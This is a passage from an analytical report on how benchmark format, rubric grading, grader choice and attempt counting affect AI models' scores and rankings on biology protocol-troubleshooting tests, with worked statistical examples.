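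Test makers could also publish two scores, one for the first answer and one for the whole list. In the PCR case these would be 30% and 55%. The gap shows how often the test-taker listed the true cause but did not rank it first. Neither a single-select score nor an ordinary free-response score measures this.

### Rubrics in LifeSciBench

*LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI and Tacit Labs, is the largest recent attempt to grade open-ended biology work with rubrics. It contains 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with PhDs and at least two years of industry experience. The tasks cover seven kinds of work, one of which includes troubleshooting, quality control and planning. Just over half of the tasks come with files, such as gel images, microscope images, instrument data or DNA sequences. The model has one chance to respond and can't ask questions.

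The rubrics contain 19,020 criteria, an average of 25 per task. Each criterion has its own point value, and the grader judges it separately. The score for a task is the points awarded divided by the points available, and a response passes if it scores at least 70%.

For the yeast PCR with both controls, a rubric of this kind might give 4 points for using the positive control to rule out the reagents, 2 points each for naming a shortage of DNA and an inhibitor, and 2 points for a check that distinguishes them. A response with everything except the check would get 8 out of 10 and pass. A response that names both causes and a suitable check but doesn't mention the control would get 6 and fail, even though the student could find the fault by following its advice. Whether that is fair depends on whether the test is meant to measure reasoning or useful results.

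GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, scored highest of the five models, earning 57.6% of the points on average but passing only 36.1% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 earned 51.9% and passed 25.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 51.5% and passed 23.6%, and Grok 4.3 earned 39.9% and passed 13.0%. On 171 tasks, no model produced a passing response. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the tasks that contained only text, but 28.1% of those with files or web links.

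On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half of the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model may produce a plausible partial answer but miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation incomplete. In a laboratory, a nearly complete diagnosis may be very useful or useless, depending on which part is missing, so neither the average points nor the pass rate is enough alone.

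A published example shows that even carefully reviewed rubrics can reward long lists. The task is to name the one or two most promising targeted therapies for a patient with cervical cancer, based on data from a tissue slide. But the rubric gives 3 points for each of five possible targets identified, and 6 more for details about one of them. A response that discusses only the two preferred targets would miss 15 of the 76 points in the rubric shown, or about 20%. It could still pass, but a model would score higher by mentioning all five targets before recommending two.

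Liu and colleagues put every task through at least two rounds of expert review, and reviewers checked that the question asked for what the rubric scored. Each task needed either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists. Independent experts also graded a sample of the responses so that the researchers could compare expert and automatic scores.

The agreement rule, like a single answer key, excludes cases on which competent scientists disagree. LifeSciBench is also OpenAI's own benchmark, and three of the five models tested, including the highest scorer, are OpenAI's. Liu and colleagues disclose this and ask readers to interpret the results accordingly.

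### The case for listed options

Free response is closer to what a scientist does, but it can be a less accurate measurement because a model grader can reject good answers and accept bad ones. These errors may also differ between the models being tested. For instance, a grader might give higher scores to answers written in a style similar to its own.

Grading free responses also costs more. Grading one response from each of five models to every LifeSciBench task takes about 95,000 separate judgements. A model grader can make them, but checking even 1% means paying specialists for about 950 judgements. The check has to be repeated whenever the grader changes, because a new grader can raise or lower scores even when the models being tested are the same. Multiple-choice scores from 2024 and 2026 can be compared without this problem.

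A more serious objection is that the key may omit correct answers. The writer of a free-response question has to anticipate every sound diagnosis, whereas the writer of a single-select item only has to make sure that one option is better than a few others. Stronger models are more likely to find diagnoses that the writer missed, so a strict key could penalise them more as they improve. The writer can add each new answer to the key, but then has to regrade all the earlier responses.

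Free-response tests can also become too easy. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four troubleshooting tests, the single-select test and the free-response TroubleshootingBench, because models may be close to the highest scores the tests can usefully measure.

Multi-select items are a reasonable compromise when a test maker has little money for grading. A model can rarely get them right by guessing, and they need no model grader. They are also cheap to mark, so a test can include more of them. With a score near 50%, chance moves the result by about six points either way on a 300-question test and about 14 points on a 50-question test. A small free-response test with an unchecked grader could therefore measure a model's ability less accurately than a large multi-select test, even though only the free-response test requires the model to think of the cause.

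## Finding and repairing errors in protocols

Protocol repair tasks fall between multiple-choice and open-ended tests. The test-taker writes the answer, but the faulty step is already in the protocol, so the steps work like a long list of candidate causes.

### Planting an error

In most of these tests, as in the original ProtocolQA, the writer plants a fault in a working protocol, describes the bad result and asks what went wrong or how to fix it. In the yeast PCR, for example, the writer might lower the hottest step of each cycle from 95 °C to 75 °C. The two strands of the template would no longer separate, the primers would have nothing to bind to, and the gel would show no band. The correct answer would be that the heating step is too cool and should be returned to 95 °C.

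BioLP-bench and OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench also start from a planted mistake, as Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues point out in *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026).

Planting an error in a protocol gives the question writer a known cause without anyone having to diagnose a real failure. However, the writer may only be predicting that the error would spoil the result, and laboratory methods often tolerate small changes. For example, lowering the heating step of a PCR to 92 °C might make no visible difference. If the writer wrongly believed that it would ruin the PCR, a marker would penalise a test-taker who correctly said it was harmless.

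### Three tests with planted errors

In Ivan Ivanov's BioLP-bench (2024), a model must find the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore changes that don't affect the outcome, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. The test covers 11 techniques, including PCR and DNA sequencing.

The harmless changes make it harder to find the error from memory. Otherwise, a model that has memorized the published protocol could pick out the altered line without working out why it matters. Suppose the yeast PCR protocol has the 75 °C error and three harmless changes: a different brand of tube, a two-minute spin instead of a one-minute spin, and a slightly lower gel voltage. Memory alone would narrow the search to four lines, and the model would still have to identify which change stops the PCR.

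In 2024, human specialists scored about 38% on BioLP-bench and OpenAI's o1-preview about 36%. The specialists were graduate students, so more experienced scientists might have done better. In the more recent assessment of Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, gpt-oss-120b scored highest at 25.0%. Code World Model scored 17.7%, Llama 4 Maverick 15.9% and Qwen3-Coder 12.5%. The 11-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and the older o1-preview may reflect a real difference between the models, but it could also have come from a different grader or prompt.

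The 95% confidence intervals on the four newer scores extend about three points either way, which corresponds to roughly 750 to 800 answers per model. The answers cover only 11 techniques, so many presumably concern similar protocols. A model that is weak on one technique could get dozens of answers wrong for the same reason, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than three points.

TroubleshootingBench guards against memorization differently, by using protocols that are not available online. A model should therefore have no remembered original to compare with the altered text. Experts wrote the error scenarios, and the test-taker has to identify and correct the error. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%, well above OpenAI's expert threshold of 36.4%.

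LABBench2's version, ProtocolQA2, has 125 tasks. Laurent and colleagues took protocols from public collections and from the experts who wrote the questions, and some of the experts' protocols were unpublished. The experts planted errors, such as a changed incubation temperature, and described hypothetical results for the model to explain.

Laurent and colleagues also chose longer and more complex protocols than those in the original ProtocolQA, and supplied some of them as PDF files. Guessing is less effective in longer protocols, since picking a step at random finds the error 10% of the time in a ten-step protocol but only 1% in a hundred-step one. A long protocol also has more steps that a careful scientist might reasonably criticise, even though the question writer didn't alter them. The described result should rule out most of these steps, provided that only the planted error could have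 caused it.

ProtocolQA2 asks for only one error because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes. This has much the same effect as accepting only the first answer.

In every group of tasks that the two benchmarks share, models were 26% to 46% less accurate on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open answers and more realistic contexts. In the protocol tasks, the answer format, the protocol length and sometimes the file type changed at once, so the drop doesn't measure how much harder the questions became without answer options.

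| | BioLP-bench | TroubleshootingBench | ProtocolQA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Common laboratory techniques | Scientists' own, not online | Public ones and experts' own |
| What the writer changes | One fatal mistake, plus harmless changes | An error scenario written by an expert | One error with a clear bad result |
| What the test-taker gives | The fatal mistake | The error and its correction | One error that explains the result |

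### Cues in the altered text

Unlike a scientist whose PCR has failed, anyone taking such a test can assume that an error exists, that it is in the text, and that there is usually only one.

If the student followed a protocol that the laboratory has used successfully for years, the probability that the text contains the cause of the failure might be only 2%. In a planted-error test it is 100%, so by the renormalisation formula every suspicious step is 50 times more likely to be the cause. A slightly odd heating temperature with a 1% probability of being the cause at the bench would have a 50% probability in the test. Test-takers who know that there is only one error can also stop looking once they find it.

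Editing can leave further clues. If the writer doubles the volume of primer solution in a recipe for a 50-microlitre reaction and changes nothing else, the volumes no longer add up to 50. If the writer deletes a washing step, a later instruction to discard the wash buffer may remain. A model could find either error by proofreading, without knowing anything about PCR.

Test makers could measure this by running the test again without the description of the bad result, much as an options-only test omits the question. A model that still found the error would not have needed the evidence from the experiment. It might have used real knowledge, but it would not have diagnosed a failure. A good molecular biologist, for example, would notice a 75 °C heating step in any PCR protocol.

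Web search offers another shortcut, because a model that finds the original of an altered public protocol can compare the two versions line by line. ProtocolQA2 contains both public and unpublished protocols, so separate scores for the two groups would help show whether models benefit from this shortcut.

### Bad reagents and poor handling

Rereading the protocol won't reveal a bad reagent or a handling mistake, because the text is correct. The pattern of successes and failures is more likely to reveal the cause.

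An error in a written protocol tends to affect everyone who follows that version. A bad batch of polymerase affects everyone who uses it, even with other protocols, and a fresh batch solves the problem. Handling mistakes often cause less regular failures. One of three identical tubes may fail, or the PCR may work when a colleague sets it up. But a habit such as never mixing the thawed reagents can make one person's experiments fail every time.

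A written test could cover these failures by pairing an unaltered protocol with evidence of this kind. The question might state that the student's yeast PCR has failed three times, while a colleague's worked on the same day with the same DNA, reagents, machine and protocol. The best answer would be that the protocol is probably sound and that the colleague should watch the student set up the next reaction.

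Unaltered protocols would also show how often a model reports errors that aren't there. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model identifies the faulty step in 80% of protocols that contain an error, but also reports a protocol error in 60% of failures that have another cause. It would score 80% on a planted-error test. If the protocol text caused only 10 of a laboratory's 100 failures, the model would identify the faulty step in 8 cases and report an error in a sound protocol in 54, so only 13% of the errors it reported would be real.

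BioLP-bench includes harmless changes to test whether a model avoids flagging sound steps as errors. Each protocol also contains one fatal mistake, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize a protocol that has none.

### Naming a fault and fixing it

Correctly diagnosing a protocol error may not save the current experiment. One version of the yeast protocol told the student to draw off material from the boundary layer during DNA extraction, when the correct step is to take only the upper layer. Correcting that line fixes the next extraction, but the student still has a tube of contaminated DNA. Rescuing the sample requires different advice, such as diluting it or purifying it again. That advice would earn no credit if the answer key contained only the corrected line.

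Some tests include error correction as a separate task. According to Sivakumar and colleagues, BioProBench, a large collection of protocol tasks from 2025, covers correcting errors and writing new protocols. But comparing one test's score for finding errors with another's score for correcting them doesn't show how much harder correction is, because the tests also use different protocols and graders.

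Marking diagnosis and repair separately within the same answer gives a cleaner comparison. If a model named the faulty step in 60% of questions, and both named and repaired it in 45%, it would have repaired three-quarters of the faults it found. A combined score of 45% would not show whether the model had more trouble with diagnosis or with repair.

### Changes that scientists really made

In August 2026, Benchling, which runs an online platform for laboratory work, described a test built without planting errors. Sivakumar and colleagues compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified on the platform for their own experiments, and drafted a question and a rubric from each difference. *K-Bench* (2026), which describes another test based on real scientific requests, points out that the mix of tasks therefore comes from laboratory practice rather than from question writers.

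The difference matters because real changes depend on a laboratory's circumstances, such as an unavailable reagent, a booked instrument or a poor earlier result. If the student with the yeast PCR had to use half as much culture, for instance, the extraction might yield less DNA, and the student might need more template in the PCR. A good answer would mention this possible change to the PCR as well as the smaller volumes in the extraction.

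BenchBench-Protocol has 149 tasks from 96 published protocols. At least two scientists reviewed each task, and all reviewers had a relevant PhD and at least three years' experience. Sivakumar and colleagues kept only tasks with one of the top two ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, rubric accuracy and overall quality.

Only 29 of the tasks are mainly about troubleshooting. The largest groups are checking an experimental plan (38 tasks) and interpreting a result (35), and 23 concern record-keeping. In a troubleshooting task, the model is given a failed or abnormal result. It must identify probable causes and give a corrective action or a diagnostic step that distinguishes between them. This is closer to laboratory work than naming the altered line, because the model may have to choose a diagnostic step.

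The model receives the scientist's question, the published protocol and internet access. It writes one answer with its reasons and can't ask for more information. A grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, then gives each criterion in the rubric 0, 1 or 2 points, where 1 means partial credit. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the weighted points earned divided by the maximum possible.

For the yeast PCR, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to using the positive control, 2 to naming both remaining causes and 3 to proposing a suitable check. A response that uses the control correctly, names only the inhibitor and proposes no check would earn 2, 1 and 0 points, for a score of (3 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0) ÷ 16, or 50%. A response that earned partial credit on every criterion would also score 50%. A score of 50% on this rubric therefore doesn't mean the same as finding 50% of the errors on BioLP-bench.

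Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% on average over ten attempts per task (95% confidence interval 56.8% to 61.5%), and the other eight models averaged between 34.1% and 47.1%. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole protocols, to account for similarities between tasks from the same source. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 had nearly equal averages, but Kimi K3 scored higher when only the best of the ten attempts counted.

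Some of the lower scores partly reflect refusals and formatting errors, which Sivakumar and colleagues scored as zero. GLM 5.2 lost 12.1% of its attempts to formatting errors, and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 7.1%. If GLM 5.2's lost answers had been as good as its others, it would have scored about 42% instead of 36.9% and moved from eighth place to fifth.

Sivakumar and colleagues did not give the tasks to human experts, so nobody knows how 59.2% compares with a working scientist's score. They relied on the reviewers to ensure the questions were answerable. They also selected difficult tasks, so the scores may understate how well the models handle everyday changes.

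The overall score is also weak evidence about troubleshooting, because troubleshooting makes up about a fifth of the tasks. Sivakumar and colleagues found large differences between types of task. Models were comparatively good at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when they needed an expert's sense of the most likely explanation or the best approach. This weakness may explain the results on troubleshooting and on adapting procedures.

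Drawing the tasks from modified protocols also limits what they can show about failures. A modified protocol records what a scientist changed, but the change alone doesn't prove what had gone wrong or that the new version worked. Expert review makes scientific errors in the answer key less likely, but it can't identify a cause that nobody documented. Sivakumar and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether models can debug real experimental failures.

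### A second grader

GPT-5.6 Terra graded the answers and was also one of the nine models tested. To check its grading, Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade the answers to 20 of the tasks with the same instructions. The table gives the original scores on all the tasks, then both graders' scores on the 20.

| Model | All 149 tasks | 20 tasks, graded by Terra | 20 tasks, graded by Opus 5 | Change in points |
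|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 65.6% | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 47.6% | 54.9% | +7.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 43.2% | 49.8% | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 46.5% | 51.3% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 42.5% | 47.9% | +5.4 |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 38.3% | 44.2% | +5.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 43.2% | +4.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 29.5% | 33.8% | +4.3 |

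The graders gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level. Opus 5 gave all nine models higher scores, by 5.7 points on average, and the 95% confidence interval for each increase excludes zero. These increases are hard to reconcile with Sivakumar and colleagues' report of no significant scoring differences between the graders. If all criteria had equal weight, Opus 5 would have given the higher mark about 15% of the time and the lower mark about 4% of the time.

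Opus 5 raised its own score most, by 10.6 points. It may give higher scores to answers written in its own style. It is also possible that a lenient grader raises scores most for answers that nearly satisfy many criteria, and that Opus 5 wrote more of those. Human specialists could help distinguish these explanations by grading the same answers without knowing which model wrote them.

There is little sign that Terra's grading was biased towards its own answers. Its score rose by 4.8 points when Opus 5 replaced it as the grader, only slightly less than the average rise. If Terra had graded its own answers much too highly, its score should have risen far less than the others or fallen.

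Opus 5 scores highest with either grader, so it doesn't lead only because it grades its own answers. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is 7.4 points when Terra grades and 10.7 when Opus 5 does. Agreement between the two graders doesn't show that either grades correctly, because both may give credit for the same plausible mistake.

### Anthropic's protocol tests

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a "troubleshooting" test in which a model must detect and fix errors in molecular biology protocols. In its separate "understanding" test, which Benchling created, the model must extend an online protocol in new directions.

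Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scored 61.1% on troubleshooting, which tests finding and fixing errors in protocols, and 78.4% on understanding, which tests extending them. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.6% on troubleshooting and 62.3% on understanding. The newer model therefore scored 16 points higher on understanding but less than two points higher on troubleshooting.

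In September 2026, Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 and two competitors. It had also removed external network access from the understanding test, and Opus 5 then scored 80.0%.

| Model | Troubleshooting | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% | 52.8% |
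| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 63.9% |

Anthropic gives no expert score for either test and doesn't report the number of questions, so small differences may be due to chance. The figures are also no longer current, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 12 points on BenchBench-Protocol and by 16 on Anthropic's understanding test, but by only five on troubleshooting. Benchling built both of the tests with large gaps, and both mainly involve changing or extending sound protocols. Opus 5's lead on BenchBench-Protocol may therefore reflect its ability to adapt a procedure more than its ability to work out why one failed.

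## How model rankings change with the format

Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 5 to 16 points on the three protocol tests that included both models. If the order of models depends on whether a test lists the answers, a laboratory that relies on multiple-choice scores could choose the wrong model.

### A lower score and a different order

Removing the answer options from a test can lower every model's score and can also change which model scores highest. In the invented figures below, the average falls by 30 points in both free-response columns, but the ranking changes only in the last one.

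| Model | With options | Free response, same order | Free response, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 75% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% | 35% |
| D | 65% | 35% | 40% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. The most common version, Spearman's, ignores the scores and uses only each model's rank. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

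ρ = 1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the "same order" column, every d is zero, so ρ is 1 even though every model lost 30 points. In the last column, A swaps with B and C swaps with D, so each model moves one place. The squares of d add up to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 60 = 0.6.

When Sivakumar and colleagues regraded 20 BenchBench-Protocol tasks with Claude Opus 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Terra, all nine scores rose, but only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the ranking (ρ = 0.97).

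Two models swap places only if the leader's score falls more than the other's and the difference is larger than its lead. In the study of news questions described earlier, removing the options lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 11 points on average and GPT-4o mini's by 21. A ten-point difference like this could reverse a lead of less than ten points. But GPT-4o mini, the older and smaller model, was probably already behind, so removing the options would have widened the gap.

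A swap between two models that are 0.1 points apart lowers the rank correlation ρ as much as a swap between two that are 20 points apart, so comparing rankings also requires checking whether the score gaps are larger than chance would produce.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that format caused a reversal in the rankings, a test maker would have to give the same models the same questions twice, once with answer options and once without. The models would need the same reasoning settings and tools both times, and the marker would have to apply the same standard.

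Keeping the marking standard the same across formats is probably the hardest part of the comparison. In the earlier question about a PCR with a 75 °C annealing step, for example, someone marking written answers might accept longer primers, which were not among the multiple-choice options. A model that often proposes unusual fixes would then rise in the ranking because of the broader standard, but the rise would look like an effect of the format.

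The test also has to be large. When two models each score near 50% on n questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 71 ÷ √n points, if their results are independent. A five-point lead therefore needs about 800 questions to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A convincing reversal needs a lead of at least two standard errors in each format. Comparing the models question by question usually requires fewer questions, because the models tend to fail many of the same ones.

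A ranking can easily reverse on a small test. Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 clinical questions with "None of the other answers". OpenAI's o3-mini led DeepSeek-R1 by 65 correct answers to 63 on the original questions and trailed it by 54 to 57 on the altered ones. The questions and marking were otherwise the same, but leads of two and three questions out of 68 could easily be chance.

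### RAND's paired questions

A RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, comes closer to the ideal design. It tested seven models on 61 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, with three runs of each. The questions are about choosing biological software for a given job, not diagnosing failures. All the models could search the web.

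The multiple-choice version listed the names of 53 software tools without describing them. Several could be correct, but the model had to pick one. In the open-ended version, the model had to name a suitable tool itself.

On the 32 questions that asked about a tool's function without further context, all seven models scored slightly higher with the list, and six scored above 80% with it. The models also generally did better with the list on the other 29 questions, which placed the choice of tool in a scenario.

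This drop is much smaller than the 31 points that models lost on medical questions without options. One reason may be that the list was too long for guessing to help much. A random guess among 53 tools has about a 2% chance of hitting any particular tool, compared with 25% among four options. Web search may also have helped the models find candidates when they had no list.

However, Lee and colleagues marked the open-ended version more leniently, also accepting suitable tools that were not among the 53. This probably raised the open-ended scores, so the list may have helped the models more than the small drop suggests.

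The study is weaker evidence about the order of the models. A score of 80% on 32 questions has a standard error of about seven points, which is too large to rank several models with similar scores. The evidence for the direction of the drop is stronger. If the list of answers made no difference and the seven results were independent, all seven would change in the same direction less than 2% of the time. The results are not fully independent, because every model answered the same questions.

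### Similar tests with different gaps

Most other evidence comes from comparing different tests. Igor Ivanov, who made BioLP-bench, noticed that models with similar scores on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA could score very differently on his open-ended test. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17% respectively. Ivanov concluded that the tests may not measure what people think they measure, and that nobody knows what causes the difference.

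Lucky guesses explain only a little of why GPT-4o's relative lead over Claude was smaller on ProtocolQA than on BioLP-bench. If every ProtocolQA question had four options and the models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, Claude would have known about 31% of the answers and GPT-4o about 37%. GPT-4o's result would then be 1.2 times as high as Claude's, compared with 2.4 times on BioLP-bench.

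On both tests, o1-preview came first, with 81% on ProtocolQA and about 36% on BioLP-bench, followed by GPT-4o and then Claude. Human experts and o1-preview both scored about half as much on BioLP-bench as on ProtocolQA, which suggests that BioLP-bench is harder. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why GPT-4o's score fell to about a third of its ProtocolQA level and Claude's to about a seventh. The tests also differed in format, protocols, harmless changes and grading, and any of these may have favored GPT-4o over Claude.

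Later scores for the Grok models include changes in ranking. The table combines two 2025 reports from xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*. The VCT figures cover only the questions without images.

| Model | VCT (text only) | ProtocolQA (multiple-choice) | BioLP-bench (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61% | 79% | 37% |
| Grok 4 | 60% | 76% | 47% |
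| Grok 4 Fast | 54.5% | – | 39.0% |

Grok 4.1 Thinking ranks first on the VCT and last on BioLP-bench. Across the three models, the rank correlation between the two tests is −0.5. With only three models, a correlation this low or lower would occur half the time if the tests were unrelated, because three of the six possible orders produce one.

Grok 4's ten-point lead over Grok 4.1 Thinking on BioLP-bench is less likely to be due to chance. It would be about two standard errors if the test had only 200 independent questions. The test probably has more questions than that, although they cover just 11 techniques and so may not be independent. Grok 4 may well be better at finding errors in protocols. But the ranking reverses only if Grok 4.1 Thinking is better on the other tests, and its leads of one and three points there could easily be due to chance.

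The order can also change between two tests that both list the answers. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 scores 54% on the VCT to Grok 4's 55%, and 79% on ProtocolQA to Grok 4's 76%. These gaps are tiny, but on FigQA, a multiple-choice test about scientific figures, Grok 4.20 leads by 66% to 29%. xAI attributes this lead to training on more than one type of input. In this case, the gap between the models depended far more on whether a test included images than on any other difference in the questions.

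A model's score on the same test can vary between reports by more than these leads. Grok 4 scores 60% on the VCT in the Grok 4.1 card and 55% in the Grok 4.20 card. The first figure excludes image questions, and the second may include them.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

The two most recent Grok models appear to swap ranks between the multiple-choice and open-ended tests, based on scores in the SpaceXAI cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6.

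| Test | Format | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Multi-select | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| LAB-Bench practical items | Multiple-choice | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Free response | 87.0% | 79.6% |

Grok 4.6 leads by 1.9 points on the VCT and trails by 7.4 on the open-ended ProtocolQA. The cards don't give the number of questions, but the full VCT has 322, and OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA has 108. If two models score p₁ and p₂ on separate samples of n questions, the standard error of the gap is

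√((p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

This gives standard errors of 3.7 points for the VCT and 5.1 for ProtocolQA, so the gaps are about 0.5 and 1.5 standard errors. Neither gap rules out that the models are equally good. Even if both gaps were real, format would not be the only possible explanation, because one test covers virology and the other covers general laboratory protocols.

The LAB-Bench practical items are closer in subject to ProtocolQA because they cover reasoning about protocols, DNA sequences and cloning. Grok 4.6 leads on these items by 9.6 points. If there were about 100 items, that lead would be 1.6 standard errors, which is also inconclusive.

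Neither lead is convincing alone, but together the two results are some evidence that the models have different strengths. Grok 4.6 goes from 9.6 points ahead to 7.4 behind, a swing of 17 points, or about 2.2 standard errors. However, this is the largest swing in the table, and comparing enough pairs of tests will turn up a large one by chance.

Results for individual questions would settle much of this. The ProtocolQA scores correspond to 94 correct answers out of 108 for Grok 4.5 and 86 for Grok 4.6. If Grok 4.5 got every question right that Grok 4.6 did, plus eight more, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time between equally good models. If instead there were 15 questions that only Grok 4.5 got right and 7 that only Grok 4.6 got right, the totals would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time.

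### Ten attempts instead of one

The best-supported reversal in model rankings on laboratory tasks comes from counting attempts differently on the same questions. Sivakumar and colleagues had each model answer every BenchBench-Protocol task ten times. To estimate the best-of-k score, they repeatedly drew k of the ten answers, kept the highest mark, and averaged the results.

| Model | One attempt | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
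|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 50.9% | 55.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 52.8% | 59.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 52.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 43.5% | 50.3% | 54.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on one attempt, but the difference is not statistically meaningful. Kimi K3 is ahead by the second attempt. It leads by more than five points on the best of ten, and the two 95% confidence intervals there don't overlap. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between the one-attempt and best-of-ten scores is 0.8. Claude Opus 5 stays first and Gemini 3.6 Flash last, while GLM 5.2 rises from eighth to fifth and GPT-5.6 Luna falls from fifth to eighth.

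Taking the best of several answers favors a model whose scores vary. Suppose one model always scores 50% for its advice on the empty PCR lane, and another scores 25% half the time and 70% the other half. The steady model has the higher average, 50% against 47.5%, but the best of ten answers from the variable model will almost always score 70%. Sivakumar and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was more consistent and followed exact constraints more closely, while some of Kimi K3's answers were weaker and others were more complete.

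Formatting errors explain part of the change. Kimi K3 scored zero on the 4.2% of its attempts that had them. If those answers had been as good as its others, its one-attempt score would have been about 47.7%, just above GPT-5.6 Sol's. Taking the best of ten attempts nearly eliminates this penalty, because a model rarely makes a formatting error in all ten. GLM 5.2, which made the most formatting errors, probably benefited from this too.

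The one-attempt ranking is more useful to a scientist who asks the model only once. Asking ten times could bring a scientist closer to the best-of-ten score, but they would have to recognise the best answer without a rubric. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore treat that score as an upper bound.

A best-of-ten score would mean little on a multiple-choice test, because ten independent blind guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time.

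### When options did not help

Listed options don't always raise scores and hide differences between models. On BixBench, a 2025 test of computational biology, models reached 17% in free response and did no better than chance on multiple choice.

If the questions had four options, a model that knew 17% of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about 38%, compared with 25% from guessing alone. To score 25%, it would have to choose correctly on only about 10% of the questions it couldn't answer in free response. That could happen if the wrong options matched common mistakes in the analysis, so that a model with a faulty result found it on the list and chose it. The model might also have abandoned some of its correct answers when it saw the alternatives, or the written answers might have been graded more leniently.

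These models are now old. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both scored 93.8% on a multiple-choice version of BixBench that gave them analysis tools by default. The early result shows that answer options don't always help, but it doesn't show that multiple-choice questions about data analysis are especially hard for models.

### Refusals, length, tools and saturation

Refusals can change a ranking even when the models' knowledge stays the same. In the RAND study, refusals and content filters lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score relative to the other models on the context-free questions. Lee and colleagues found such blocks in both formats for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If a model refuses more often when writing an answer than when choosing one, removing the options will lower its rank for a reason unrelated to troubleshooting ability.

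Companies also handle refusals differently, which affects comparisons between their models. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the VCT when SpaceXAI tested it without safeguards, almost ten points above the 55.78% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. Excluding the questions that Astra refused would raise its score to about 60% and roughly halve the gap. Counting every refusal as correct would reduce the gap to about two points.

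The length of an answer matters only on open-ended tests, where the model writes its own. Suppose model X names a single cause for each failed experiment and is right 45% of the time. Model Y lists five causes, and the true one is first on its list 40% of the time and somewhere on it 60% of the time. If only the first answer counts, X scores five points higher. If any mention of the true cause counts, Y scores 15 points higher. The test maker can't tell from either result which model would do better on a single-select version, where both have to choose one cause.

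Different search tools can have a similar effect. In the RAND study, all seven models used the same search service for these questions. In BenchBench-Protocol, GPT-5.6 Sol used OpenAI's own search tool, while Kimi K3 and the other open models used Exa, a separate service. Sivakumar and colleagues list this as a limitation, because each score reflects both the model and its search tool. A better search tool could help more in free response, where the model has to find candidate causes, than on a test that lists them.

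A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate the models. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 tied at 93.8% on BixBench, so their scores do not show which is better at computational biology. Near the top, a slightly worse model can also outscore a better one by giving some of the same wrong answers as the answer key.

Removing the options can make a saturated test useful again. If two models tie at 94% with options but score 60% and 50% without them, free response has separated them. This differs from a reversal because the multiple-choice test never put either model ahead.

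## What the scores say about help to novices in the laboratory

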